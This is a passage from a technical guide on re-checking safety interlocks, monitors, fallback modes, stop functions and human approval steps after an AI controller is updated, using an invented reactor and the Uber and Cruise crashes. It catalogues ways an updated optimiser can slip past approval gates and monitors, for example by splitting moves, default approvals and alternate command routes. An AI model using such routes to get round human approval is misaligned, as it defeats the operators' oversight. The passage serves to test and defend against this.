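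Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the top of the range for Volvo's pedestrian braking. But a British research centre repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities.

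Uber resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's braking switched on. It had solved both technical obstacles by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. When a supplier says that a new AI component is incompatible with a safeguard, the engineers should ask what it would take to run both. They should treat switching the safeguard off as a separate change that needs its own review.

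### More demands on an unchanged trip

An update can leave a plant less safe even when the interlock is fully independent, because the interlock may have to act more often. Suppose the reactor's records for the past ten years contain one disturbance of 18 °C or more and thirty of 12 °C or more. The old optimiser usually ran the reactor at 182 °C, so a disturbance had to add 18 °C to reach the 200 °C trip, which gives 0.1 demands on the interlock a year. The new optimiser runs it at 188 °C, so 12 °C is enough and the rate rises to 3 demands a year. The estimate of 0.1 is based on a single event, so the true rate could easily have been several times higher or lower.

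Suppose also that the trip develops 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year. Such a failure stops the trip from acting and gives no sign until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. Technicians test it once a year. Three quantities determine the accident rate H: the failure rate λ, the demand rate D and the time between tests T. The formula takes four steps:

1. Just after a test, the trip works. In any short period dt, it fails with probability λ dt. The chance of two failures in one year is negligible because λT is only 0.01.
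2. If it fails at time t, it stays failed for the remaining time T − t, until the next test.
3. Demands arrive at random, so the chance of at least one demand in the remaining time is 1 − e^(−D(T − t)).
4. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up over the whole interval gives λ[T − (1 − e^(−DT))/D] accidents per interval. Dividing by T gives the rate per year:

H = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

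With 0.1 demands a year, H is about 0.00048, or one accident in 2,070 years. With 3 demands a year, it is 0.0068, or one in 146 years. The update makes accidents about 14 times more frequent, although the trip is as reliable as before.

The formula assumes that the yearly test finds every failure, that technicians repair the trip immediately, and that the plant stays shut after an accident until they have repaired it. It also assumes that demands don't wear the trip out and that their average rate is constant. It counts every demand on a failed trip as an accident, although an operator might start the quench by hand in time.

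The usual shortcut, given earlier, multiplies the demand rate by the average pfd. A trip that fails at a random moment in the year stays failed for half a year on average, so its average pfd is λT/2, or 0.005. The shortcut works well when demands are rare and badly when they are common:

| Demands a year | Accidents a year, full formula | Accidents a year, demand rate × average pfd |
|---|---|---|
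| 0.1 | 0.00048 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.0090 | 0.05 |

At 3 demands a year, the shortcut gives 0.015 accidents a year, which is too high because the accident rate can't exceed the failure rate λ of 0.01 a year. The shortcut counts every demand after a failure as a separate accident, but the first such demand would reveal the failure and stop the plant.

The average pfd can also make a trip look safer than it is. An engineer who looks only at the pfd sees 0.005, within the SIL 2 band, both before and after the update. But at 3 demands a year, IEC 61508 rates the trip by dangerous failures per hour instead. In Lundteigen's table, SIL 2 then requires fewer than one failure in a million hours. The trip's 0.01 failures a year come to about 1.1 in a million hours, so the update has lowered it to SIL 1 even though nobody changed the trip itself.

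More frequent testing lowers H, which for a given failure rate depends only on D multiplied by T. But with 30 times as many demands, technicians would have to test 30 times as often, or every 12 days, to restore the old accident rate. Monthly tests would leave the rate at about 0.0012, more than twice the old figure, and each test adds a risk that someone will leave the trip disconnected.

A real demand reveals a failed trip only by letting the reactor overheat. Reducing the number of demands, for example with the temperature cap, is therefore a better remedy than relying on them to test the trip, though some engineers may argue that they do so without extra work.

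### Where to put the temperature cap

The cap limits the setpoint, which the reactor can overshoot. Suppose that three minutes pass between the moment the reactor reaches the setpoint and the moment it stops heating up, because the thermometer responds slowly and the cooling takes time to work. The overshoot is then:

overshoot = heating rate × delay

With the old optimiser, the reactor heats by at most 2 °C a minute and overshoots by up to 6 °C. The engineers never saw an overshoot of more than 4 °C because the old optimiser rarely used the full rate. If the reactor is heading for the 190 °C cap, it can therefore peak at 196 °C, which is below the trip. The new optimiser can heat the reactor by 4 °C a minute, so the overshoot can reach 12 °C and the peak 202 °C. The new optimiser can therefore set off the trip while obeying the cap, even without a disturbance. These trips would be in addition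 to the three a year in the earlier calculation.

A longer delay has the same effect, and the two multiply. The impact analysis noted that the new optimiser may need a smoother temperature signal. If the smoothing adds one minute, the peaks from a 190 °C cap are:

| Heating rate | 3-minute delay | 4-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C a minute | 196 °C | 198 °C |
| 4 °C a minute | 202 °C | 206 °C |

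The old arrangement left 4 °C between the highest peak and the trip. To keep that margin with the faster heating and a three-minute delay, the engineers have to lower the cap to 184 °C. But the new optimiser's advantage comes largely from running at 188 °C, so a lower cap would remove most of it. They could instead keep the cap at 190 °C, which still allows running at 188 °C, and give up the faster heating by limiting the rate to 2 °C a minute.

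Even these numbers are slightly optimistic. The reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter, so the heating rate rises during the delay. The engineers should confirm the new cap in a simulator that models the reaction.

### Three ways to enforce a limit

A fixed cap is the simplest action constraint. Constraints that account for the plant's state let the AI component do more when there is enough safety margin, but they depend on more assumptions that an update can break.

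**Switching to a trusted controller.** The Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The complex controller runs the system as long as the simple one could still rescue it. In the reactor, the conventional controller would be the trusted one. Suppose the switching software checks the temperature once a minute. The optimiser could heat the reactor for one more minute before the next check, and the three-minute delay follows. The latest safe point for switching is therefore:

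switching temperature = 200 °C − heating rate × 4 minutes

This gives a switch setting of 192 °C for the old optimiser and 184 °C for the new one. If the engineers leave the switch at 192 °C, the reactor can reach 208 °C. If they move it to 184 °C, the switch takes control from the optimiser before the reactor reaches its usual 188 °C. The next section covers whether the conventional controller can cope with taking over when the reactor is hotter.

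The engineers could have avoided this problem by calculating the switching point from the heaters' maximum output instead of the old optimiser's behaviour. Such a limit remains valid after any change to the optimiser, but it fails if the plant changes, for example when a new catalyst speeds up the reaction.

**Filtering individual actions.** A shield checks each action the AI component proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to danger. Wang and colleagues list shielding as a representative defence for the stage where decisions become physical actions. Engineers build a shield by writing a simplified model of the system and calculating which states are safe, meaning at least one action will always be available to keep the system out of danger. The shield then allows an action only if every outcome of that action in the model is a safe state.

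A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the reactor's shield adds the effect of each proposed move to the measured temperature and checks the result. This works with one move every ten minutes because each move has taken effect before the next. With one move a minute and a three-minute delay, up to three earlier moves don't yet show on the thermometer. If each adds 2 °C, the shield works from a temperature that is up to 6 °C too low. An update can also add a kind of action that the model doesn't include, or change the scale of an existing one. But making the model more cautious can lead the shield to block all useful work, as a robot example in the section on testing shows.

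**Control barrier functions.** These restrict how fast a system may approach a limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. For the reactor, h could be 200 °C minus the temperature. The software then adjusts the AI component's commands as little as possible while making sure that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. With α = 0.2 per minute, the reactor may heat up by 4 °C a minute at 180 °C, by 2 °C a minute at 190 °C and by 1 °C a minute at 195 °C. Since h can shrink by at most a fixed proportion of itself each minute, it never reaches zero, and the reactor never reaches 200 °C.

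This proof assumes that commands take effect immediately. With a three-minute delay, an optimiser that always heats as fast as the rule allows can take the reactor from 180 °C to about 202 °C. The old optimiser waited ten minutes between moves and seldom used its full allowance, so the flaw may never have shown up. In this simple model, the reactor stays below 200 °C if α multiplied by the delay is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With α = 0.1 the product is 0.3 and the guarantee holds again, but the rule lets the reactor heat up only half as fast.

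All three methods also require information about the system's current state. If a driverless car's shield gets pedestrians' positions from the updated vision model, it will allow the car to drive into a pedestrian the model has missed. After an update, engineers should therefore check the enforcement software's rules and trace where its inputs come from.

A limit can also prevent the safe action. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9 on that road. It also limited how abruptly braking could begin. The NTSB reports that after the crash, Uber quadrupled the second limit and stopped suppressing emergency braking. The company saw no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. For the reactor, the engineers should limit how fast the optimiser may heat the vessel but let it cool the vessel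 as fast as the equipment safely allows.

### Monitors calibrated on the old model

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), explains that correct labels are often unavailable during operation, so runtime monitors judge the AI component by substitutes such as changes in the inputs or in the pattern of predictions. Confidence scores and signals from inside the model can serve the same purpose. But engineers learn what a given value of such a signal means by observing one particular version of the model.

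Suppose the reactor hands over to its conventional controller when the optimiser's confidence falls below 0.9. The engineers chose this threshold because the old version was wrong in 2 percent of cases at that score. The new version may be more accurate overall and still be wrong in 6 percent of the cases it scores at 0.9. With the same threshold, the monitor would then let through three times as many errors at that score. To recalibrate the threshold, the engineers collect proposals from the new version, find out which were wrong, and look for the score at which the error rate is 2 percent. This takes a lot of data. Even 500 cases near the right score would contain only about ten errors, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1 to almost 4 percent.

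A better model can also make a monitor slower to detect faults. Suppose another monitor compares the optimiser's temperature forecasts with the thermometer and raises an alarm when they differ by 3 °C. The old version's forecasts were typically off by 1 °C, so a 3 °C error was unusual enough to suggest a fault. The new version's forecasts are typically off by 0.5 °C, so a 2 °C error now strongly suggests a fault, but it doesn't trigger the alarm. Halving the threshold to 1.5 °C would restore the old sensitivity.

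Monitors that read a model's intermediate calculations depend even more closely on the model's version. A neural network calculates thousands of intermediate numbers on the way to its answer, and a small classifier called a probe can be trained to recognise from them when the answer is likely to be wrong. Retraining the network can change what these numbers represent, so a probe fitted to the old version may be unreliable on the new one.

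Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built such a monitor for classifiers that screen language model output for unsafe content. They fitted one probe to the "safe" verdicts and another to the "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict lets harmful content through, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks harmless content. The system followed its policy better with separate probes than with a single probe in all 60 comparisons. They then gradually added harmful content of ten kinds that were absent from the probes' training data, with ten runs for each kind. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up about 12 percent of the traffic.

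They also tested how much updating the system needs after an alarm. Updating only the probes restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases when the number of labelled examples was tightly limited, and in 87 when the limit was looser. The procedure resets the monitor's reference level after every successful repair. If the classifier needs retraining, the researchers refit the probes from scratch because the classifier's internal signals have changed.

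These success rates are for text filters, and another language model judged most of the results, so they don't show how well a repaired monitor would work on a reactor. The order of work does carry over, because a probe fitted to one version has no established meaning for the next. Engineers should treat every monitor that reads the model's scores or internal signals as out of service until they have recalibrated it on the new version. Sandoval and Topcu also point out that their monitor can miss a decline that leaves its alarm counts unchanged, so even a freshly calibrated monitor can't replace the trip. A thermometer with a limit derived from the chemistry needs no recalibration when the optimiser changes.

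### Can the AI component change freely inside a fixed envelope?

Some engineers reason that if fixed interlocks and limits keep the system safe whatever the AI component does, developers should be able to change the component as often as they like. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight-control software. The aircraft's own systems monitor its flight limits, and control can return to the normal F-16 software and a safety pilot.

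Between December 2022 and September 2023, a programme at the defence research agency DARPA flew AI pilots on the X-62A aircraft in 21 test flights. Protections around the AI allowed the team to change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to 2,000 feet. According to DARPA, the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

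But those protections went beyond a fixed envelope. Trained pilots watched every manoeuvre, ready to take over, and the flights followed test rules in controlled airspace. Limits on one aircraft's speed and loads can't stop it from hitting another, so keeping the two aircraft apart depended partly on the rules and the pilots. A plant that copied only the automatic limits would have much weaker protection.

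The sample of 21 flights is also small. Even if no pilot had needed to intervene, it would show with 95 percent confidence only that interventions were necessary on fewer than about 13 percent of flights. And because the software kept changing, the flights didn't all test the same system.

The reactor shows another limit to the argument. Its trip is close to an ideal envelope, but the new optimiser still makes accidents 14 times more frequent because the trip is needed more often. A fixed envelope limits the harm from each mistake only when it works, and the AI component affects how often it is needed.

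The claim is much easier to defend if the engineers also limit the number of demands. Suppose they test the reactor's trip every year and want its failures to lead to less than one accident in 1,000 years. The formula for H then allows about one demand every five years. Developers could change the optimiser freely as long as simulations showed that it stayed within this allowance, the heating rate and delays stayed within their limits, and the trip remained independent. Engineers can also use the allowance to detect problems in service. At one demand every five years, the chance of two or more in the first year is less than 2 percent, so a second trip within a year of an update is a good reason to withdraw the update.

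## Re-examining degraded modes and ways to stop

When the optimiser is faulty or its output is uncertain, the invented reactor's conventional controller can take over and cool the vessel to 175 °C. This controller is unchanged, but it has never taken over from the new optimiser. If the takeover fails, only the trip and the quench remain, so the engineers re-examine this degraded mode together with the ways to stop.

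### Returning the reactor to conventional control

A return to conventional control has four stages: detecting the fault, deciding to switch, handing over, and running stably in the degraded mode.

| Stage | In the invented reactor | What an update can break |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A fault signal or low confidence shows that the optimiser is in trouble | The new version fails without raising the signal |
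| Decision | Switching logic or an operator chooses the conventional controller | The system switches too late, or back and forth |
| Handover | The controller takes charge and cools the reactor to 175 °C | It starts from a state that nobody tuned it for |
| Stable running | The controller holds 175 °C until the optimiser is fit to return | The rest of the plant no longer suits 175 °C |

The reactor may keep heating up during these stages. Suppose the main cooling fails and the contents heat up by 2 °C a minute. The conventional controller can open a reserve cooling circuit, which the optimiser can't use. Detection takes two minutes, the decision one and the handover one, and the reserve cooling needs another three to take effect. In those seven minutes the reactor heats up by 14 °C. The reactor used to run at 182 °C, so it would have peaked at 196 °C. Starting from 188 °C, it would reach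 202 °C, and the trip would act before the degraded mode could help. The engineers have to shorten the sequence by more than a minute or keep the reactor below 186 °C.

**Detection** can get worse even when the model gets better. Suppose the old optimiser had 20 faults a year and raised the fault signal for 19 of them, while the new one has 10 and raises it for 7. The new version has half as many faults, but three a year are silent instead of one. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that gives no sign of trouble when it loses track of a hidden obstacle. It predicts a clear path and may then have too little time to stop. The engineers can look for silent faults by feeding the new optimiser bad inputs, such as a frozen thermometer reading, and counting how often it raises the signal.

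The faster optimiser creates a new problem at the decision stage because it makes a proposal every minute. Its confidence can cross the 0.9 threshold many times in an hour, and the reactor would switch between controllers each time. A simple remedy is to set a stricter condition for switching back to the optimiser than for switching away from it. For example, its confidence might have to stay above 0.95 for half an hour before an operator may switch it back on.

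The **handover** depends on where it starts. Suppose the conventional controller cools the reactor by 0.4 °C a minute for every degree above 175 °C, up to the equipment's maximum of 4 °C a minute. It acts on a temperature that is three minutes old, so it keeps cooling for a while after the reactor has passed 175 °C. If the new optimiser's smoother temperature signal adds a minute, the controller suffers too, because it reads the same thermometers. A simple model gives these lowest temperatures:

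| Temperature at handover | 3-minute delay | 4-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 182 °C | 170 °C | 167 °C |
| 188 °C | 168 °C | 164 °C |

Overcooling a reactor can be dangerous because the reaction slows down and unreacted material collects in the vessel. When the temperature rises again, that material can react all at once. Suppose the operating manual therefore sets a minimum of 165 °C. The hotter start and the slower signal together take the reactor below this limit, though neither does alone, so an engineer who tested each change separately would approve both.

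The slower signal also affects what happens next. In this model, the temperature settles only if

0.4 × delay in minutes < π/2, or about 1.57

A three-minute delay gives 1.2, so the swings die out, but a four-minute delay gives 1.6, so they continue. The engineers can restore stability by making the controller respond more gently, but this changes the degraded mode, which then needs its own tests.

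Stable running also depends on equipment that the controller doesn't manage. Suppose the reaction speed doubles with every 10 °C and the plant adjusts the feed of raw material to match. At 182 °C the feed is about 1.6 times what the reactor can use at 175 °C, and at 188 °C it is about 2.5 times. If nobody reduces the feed after a handover from 188 °C to 175 °C, about 60 percent of the incoming material initially goes unreacted. An old instruction to cut the feed by 40 percent, which was enough for a handover from 182 °C, would no longer be enough.

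Finally, the optimiser has to be able to take over again. If its training data came only from normal running near 188 °C, it may behave badly when it starts at 175 °C. The engineers should test handing control back to the optimiser as well as taking it away, since operators will want to restore full production quickly.

### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint advice of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It makes three recommendations about degraded modes for critical infrastructure:

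- Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI component's outputs become too poor or unsafe.
- Provide fail-safe mechanisms that return any process using AI to conventional automation or manual control.
- Write the new ways in which the system can fail, and how to bypass or replace the AI component, into the existing safety and incident procedures.

The agencies also advise owners to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, and to give the operator control over switching them off. Otherwise, plant staff may discover during a fault that only the supplier can disable the AI built into their equipment.

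The advice on updates is much less detailed. It recommends that owners regularly update and validate their models and refine them in simulation before deployment, but it doesn't mention rechecking the thresholds, the handover or the list of failures afterwards. The reactor's owners could validate the new optimiser's accuracy as advised and still have a degraded mode that cools the reactor to 164 °C.

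Such checks could become more necessary if operators move software safety thresholds from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour. CISA and its partners write that operators can do this as their processes mature. An anomaly detector learns what is normal from one version of the AI component, so it would need recalibrating after every update, like the monitors in the previous section.

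The document is a voluntary 25-page overview for many industries and can't replace a plant's own change procedure. The plant can add a rule that no new version goes into service until someone has repeated the handover test, starting from the temperatures at which that version runs.

### Medical devices that adjust treatment automatically

A physiologic closed-loop device measures a patient's condition and adjusts the treatment to match, for example by reading blood pressure and setting the dose of a drug. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding recommendations on the design, testing and labelling of these devices. The devices enter a degraded mode, called fallback mode, when they can't continue automatic control, perhaps because a sensor has come loose.

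Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, a commentary on the 2021 draft, that the patient is part of the control loop. Clinicians may become less involved in responding to changes in the patient's condition. A nurse who answers the fallback alarm may therefore not know what the device has been doing for the past hour, and an update may have made that harder to guess.

Stopping the treatment isn't always safe, because a patient may need the drug to keep their blood pressure up. Whether holding the last dose is a safe alternative depends on how the control software varies the dose. Suppose the old version of a pump's software varies it between 4 and 6 millilitres an hour. The new version keeps blood pressure steadier by giving short bursts, so the dose varies between 0 and 12, with the same average of 5. If the sensor fails during a burst, the fallback mode holds the dose at 12,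 more than twice what the patient needs. If the sensor fails between bursts, the fallback mode holds the dose at 0 and the patient gets none of the drug.

The new version would pass a test of blood-pressure control more easily than the old one. To find the problem, the manufacturer has to disconnect the sensor at many moments and track the simulated patient afterwards. The manufacturer could then make the pump fall back to the average dose over the last half hour, or to a dose that a clinician has set in advance. A predetermined change control plan should require every retrained version to pass this disconnection test.

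### Ways to stop a machine

For a machine, a degraded mode may be less useful than a stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

| Stop category | What happens | What an update can break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors and other actuators goes off immediately | A faster machine coasts further, and a robot may drop what it is holding |
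| 1 | The machine stops under power, then the power goes off | The stop takes longer than the designers allowed |
| 2 | The machine stops under power, and the power stays on | The new version may command a movement while someone is close |

An emergency stop has to be category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which brakes the machine under power before cutting it. Which one is safer depends on the machine. Category 0 works even if the control software has failed, but with category 1 the machine may stop sooner and hold its load while braking.

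Suppose an invented robot arm makes a category 1 stop by slowing down at 2 metres per second squared, and a timer cuts the power after 0.6 seconds. The stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration. The distance is

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 1 metre per second, the arm takes 0.5 seconds and 25 centimetres to stop. An update that raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second increases these to 0.75 seconds and 56 centimetres. The timer now cuts the power while the arm is still moving at 0.3 metres per second. Any light curtain that triggers the stop may also be too close to the arm, because the engineers placed it for the shorter distance.

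The emergency stop shouldn't pass through the AI component's software, because a frozen computer can't respond to a stop request. Usually, the button opens an electrical circuit, which releases the power relay and cuts the power. An update can undermine this without changing the button, for instance by adding a large "stop" icon to the operator's screen. The icon only sends a message to the software, but people may come to use it because it is closer. After an update, the engineers should press the real button with the AI computer switched off, with it frozen, and with it commanding full power. They should also remove or relabel any icon that looks like an emergency stop but isn't one.

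### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a separate clock that triggers a response if a computer's regular signal doesn't arrive in time. Suppose the old optimiser sends the signal after each 20-second calculation, and the watchdog switches to the conventional controller after 30 seconds without a signal. If the new optimiser needs 40 seconds per calculation, the watchdog would switch it off every time.

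An engineer could extend the wait to 60 seconds. This would delay detection by half a minute, during which a cooling failure would heat the reactor by 1 °C. The effect is small, but the time budget for the handover has to include the delay.

Moving the signal into a separate small program that sends it every ten seconds would be worse. The needless switching would stop, but the watchdog would check only that the small program was running, and the optimiser could be stuck for hours without the watchdog reacting. Engineers should make the signal depend on a fresh calculation that has passed basic checks. Even then, the watchdog detects only a missing signal, so it will not react to an optimiser that proposes a dangerous temperature every minute, on schedule.

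The engineers also need to know what the watchdog does when time runs out, because many watchdogs restart the computer. If a larger model takes four minutes to load instead of 20 seconds, the reactor could go without a controller for most of that time. The watchdog should hand control to the conventional controller before restarting the computer.

### Testing from sensor to actuator

In the invented reactor, the trip at 200 °C starts the quench, which floods the vessel with a liquid that stops the reaction. The thermometer, relay and valve may each pass a separate test while the whole path fails, for example because somebody connected the relay to the wrong valve. To check the whole path at once, technicians run an end-to-end test with no reactants in the vessel. They heat the trip's thermometer past 200 °C and measure how long a harmless test liquid takes to arrive.

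The time matters as much as the result, because a technician who records only "passed" would not notice the safety margin shrinking. Suppose the whole path takes 60 seconds and the quench works reliably only up to 205 °C. A reactor that heats up from 200 °C at 2 °C a minute reaches 202 °C before the quench takes effect, which leaves a margin of 3 °C. At the new optimiser's 4 °C a minute, it reaches 204 °C. If the valve then becomes 15 seconds slower with age, the reactor reaches 205 °C and no margin is left.

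Testing the quench on an empty vessel doesn't show that it can stop the reaction, because an empty vessel doesn't release heat. The engineers still need a calculation or a small-scale experiment to show that the quench will work when the new optimiser runs the reactor hotter and fuller. They should also run the test while the optimiser is calling for heat, to check whether the optimiser can counteract the shutdown.

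### The Cruise collision

A manoeuvre meant to reach a safe state can itself cause injury. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped, but its software classified the accident as a side-impact collision and the taxi began to pull over. It dragged the woman, who was pinned underneath, 20 feet and severely injured her.

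Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of a robotaxi accident. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the taxi failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the vehicle had hit her and had its own position wrong. As a result, it continued moving instead of making an emergency stop.

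Cruise made its taxis pull over after a minor side impact because a car that stays in its lane may cause another collision. But the choice between pulling over and staying put relied on the car's perception, which had just failed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate how an error at an early stage can spread to later ones.

An update could produce the same result as the errors Exponent listed, although none of those was a faulty update. If a retrained model labels more collisions as side impacts, the car will pull over more often, even though nobody has edited the rule for pulling over. Engineers should therefore list the information each safety manoeuvre depends on and ask what happens if it is wrong. Staying put needs less information than driving away, so it is usually the better choice after a collision the car can't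 interpret, though not if, for example, the car has stopped on a railway crossing.

The case also shows why incident logs should continue until the machine is in its final position and somebody has confirmed that it is safe. A log that ended at the first stop would leave out the dragging, which was the most important failure. In early communications, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed and Fortune cites. Cruise later acknowledged that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

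### Falling back on people

Many degraded modes hand control to a person, which works only if the person can still do the job. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Direct evidence of this skill loss is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found such evidence in only one study.

That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined how well doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction.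 They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to allow time for doctors to get used to the system.

The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The difference was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

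The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. It used existing records, and the patients differed between the periods. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result.

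Another figure in the study supports this caution. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent, though the difference could be chance. If the AI helps, something else may have lowered detection in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. The number of advanced adenomas (those more likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

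A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
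| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. The trial had little data on inexperienced doctors, some of whom did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they may also have improved with experience. The results don't rule out a modest decline among experienced doctors, but they make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, to the extent that the two measures are comparable.

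Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once people get used to working alone. That would help little in a control room, because an operator who takes over from a failed optimiser has been relying on it until that moment, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

But the Polish doctors had far more practice than most operators of a manual mode, since they still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI after its introduction. If AI did make them worse, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, and reduced attention is a better one. In that case, an annual drill might keep operators familiar with the controls without making them more alert when the optimiser fails. Neither study tested people who work manually only a few hours a year, so the 6-point drop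 is not a sound basis for predicting how operators will perform.

A more reliable update can further reduce crews' practice at manual control. Suppose failures of the reactor's old optimiser required manual control 12 times a year, and five crews shared the work, so each crew took over about 2.4 times a year. If the new version fails this way twice a year, each crew will take over about once every two and a half years.

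The engineers can schedule supervised manual shifts and measure how well each crew controls the reactor without the optimiser. They should take the first measurement before the update, since they can't get that baseline later. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors, vibration or their own senses. If a crew can't bring a simulated reactor under control within the six minutes that the new optimiser leaves before the trip, the plant shouldn't count manual control as a safeguard for that fault. The plant then needs an automatic degraded mode, or a lower operating temperature that gives the crew more time.

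## Re-examining human approval steps

An operator at the hypothetical reactor has to approve every setpoint move above 2 °C, and the new optimiser does not change that rule. The rule protects the plant only if every action its designers meant to cover still triggers a request, and if the operator can still recognise a wrong proposal. The engineers can check the first condition in an afternoon, but finding out how well operators judge the proposals takes longer and gives less certain answers.

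### Testing whether the request still appears

The engineers connect the new optimiser to a simulated reactor and make it attempt actions that should need approval. Each time, they check that an approval request appears and that nothing moves until someone responds to it.

| Gap | How an update can open it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of action | The new version can also change the feed rate, which the rule doesn't mention | List every command the new version can send and attempt each one |
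| Moves split into parts | A climb of 15 °C becomes eight moves of 1.9 °C | Make a large climb in small moves and see when a request appears |
| Default answers | A redesigned screen preselects "approve", so pressing Enter agrees | Press Enter, close the window, switch the screen off |
| Time-outs | A proposal counts as approved after five minutes without an answer | Leave one request unanswered, then ten at once |
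| Changed proposals | The optimiser revises its proposal while the operator is reading it | Change the proposal during review and see which version takes effect |
| Other routes | A maintenance account, a remote page or an "approve all" button also passes commands | Match the controller's log against the approval log |

The approval rule for the reactor covers only setpoint moves because the old optimiser could do nothing else. A safer rule requires approval for any command that isn't on a list of exemptions, so a new kind of action triggers a request even if nobody anticipated it.

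The engineers can catch split moves by applying the 2 °C limit to the total climb in any ten minutes, which was the old optimiser's pace. The operator will then get more approval requests.

An unanswered approval request should normally count as a refusal. But if this rule also covers reductions in temperature, a proposal to cool the reactor quickly would lapse if the operator was busy. The engineers should exempt cooling from approval, down to the temperature at which overcooling becomes dangerous.

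Matching the approval log against the controller's own record of setpoint changes is the most useful of these tests because it can find routes around the approval step that nobody suspected. Every change of more than 2 °C should have an approval with the same value and an earlier time. Any change without one reached the controller by another route. The plant can keep running this comparison after release with almost no extra work.

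### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied people who had learned when to trust a model and then received a more accurate one. They hired online workers to play a game in which a simulated adviser labelled objects as defective or not. For each object, the worker could accept the label or use a calculation that was always right. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the calculation earned nothing.

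The adviser labelled about 80 percent of the objects correctly. At that rate, accepting every label earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by noticing where the adviser failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers replaced it with an adviser that was right 85 percent of the time. Some workers got a new adviser that made no new kinds of mistake, and their results improved. Others got one that failed on objects the old adviser had labelled correctly. These workers did worse than people who had kept the less accurate adviser, because they had to relearn the pattern of failures.

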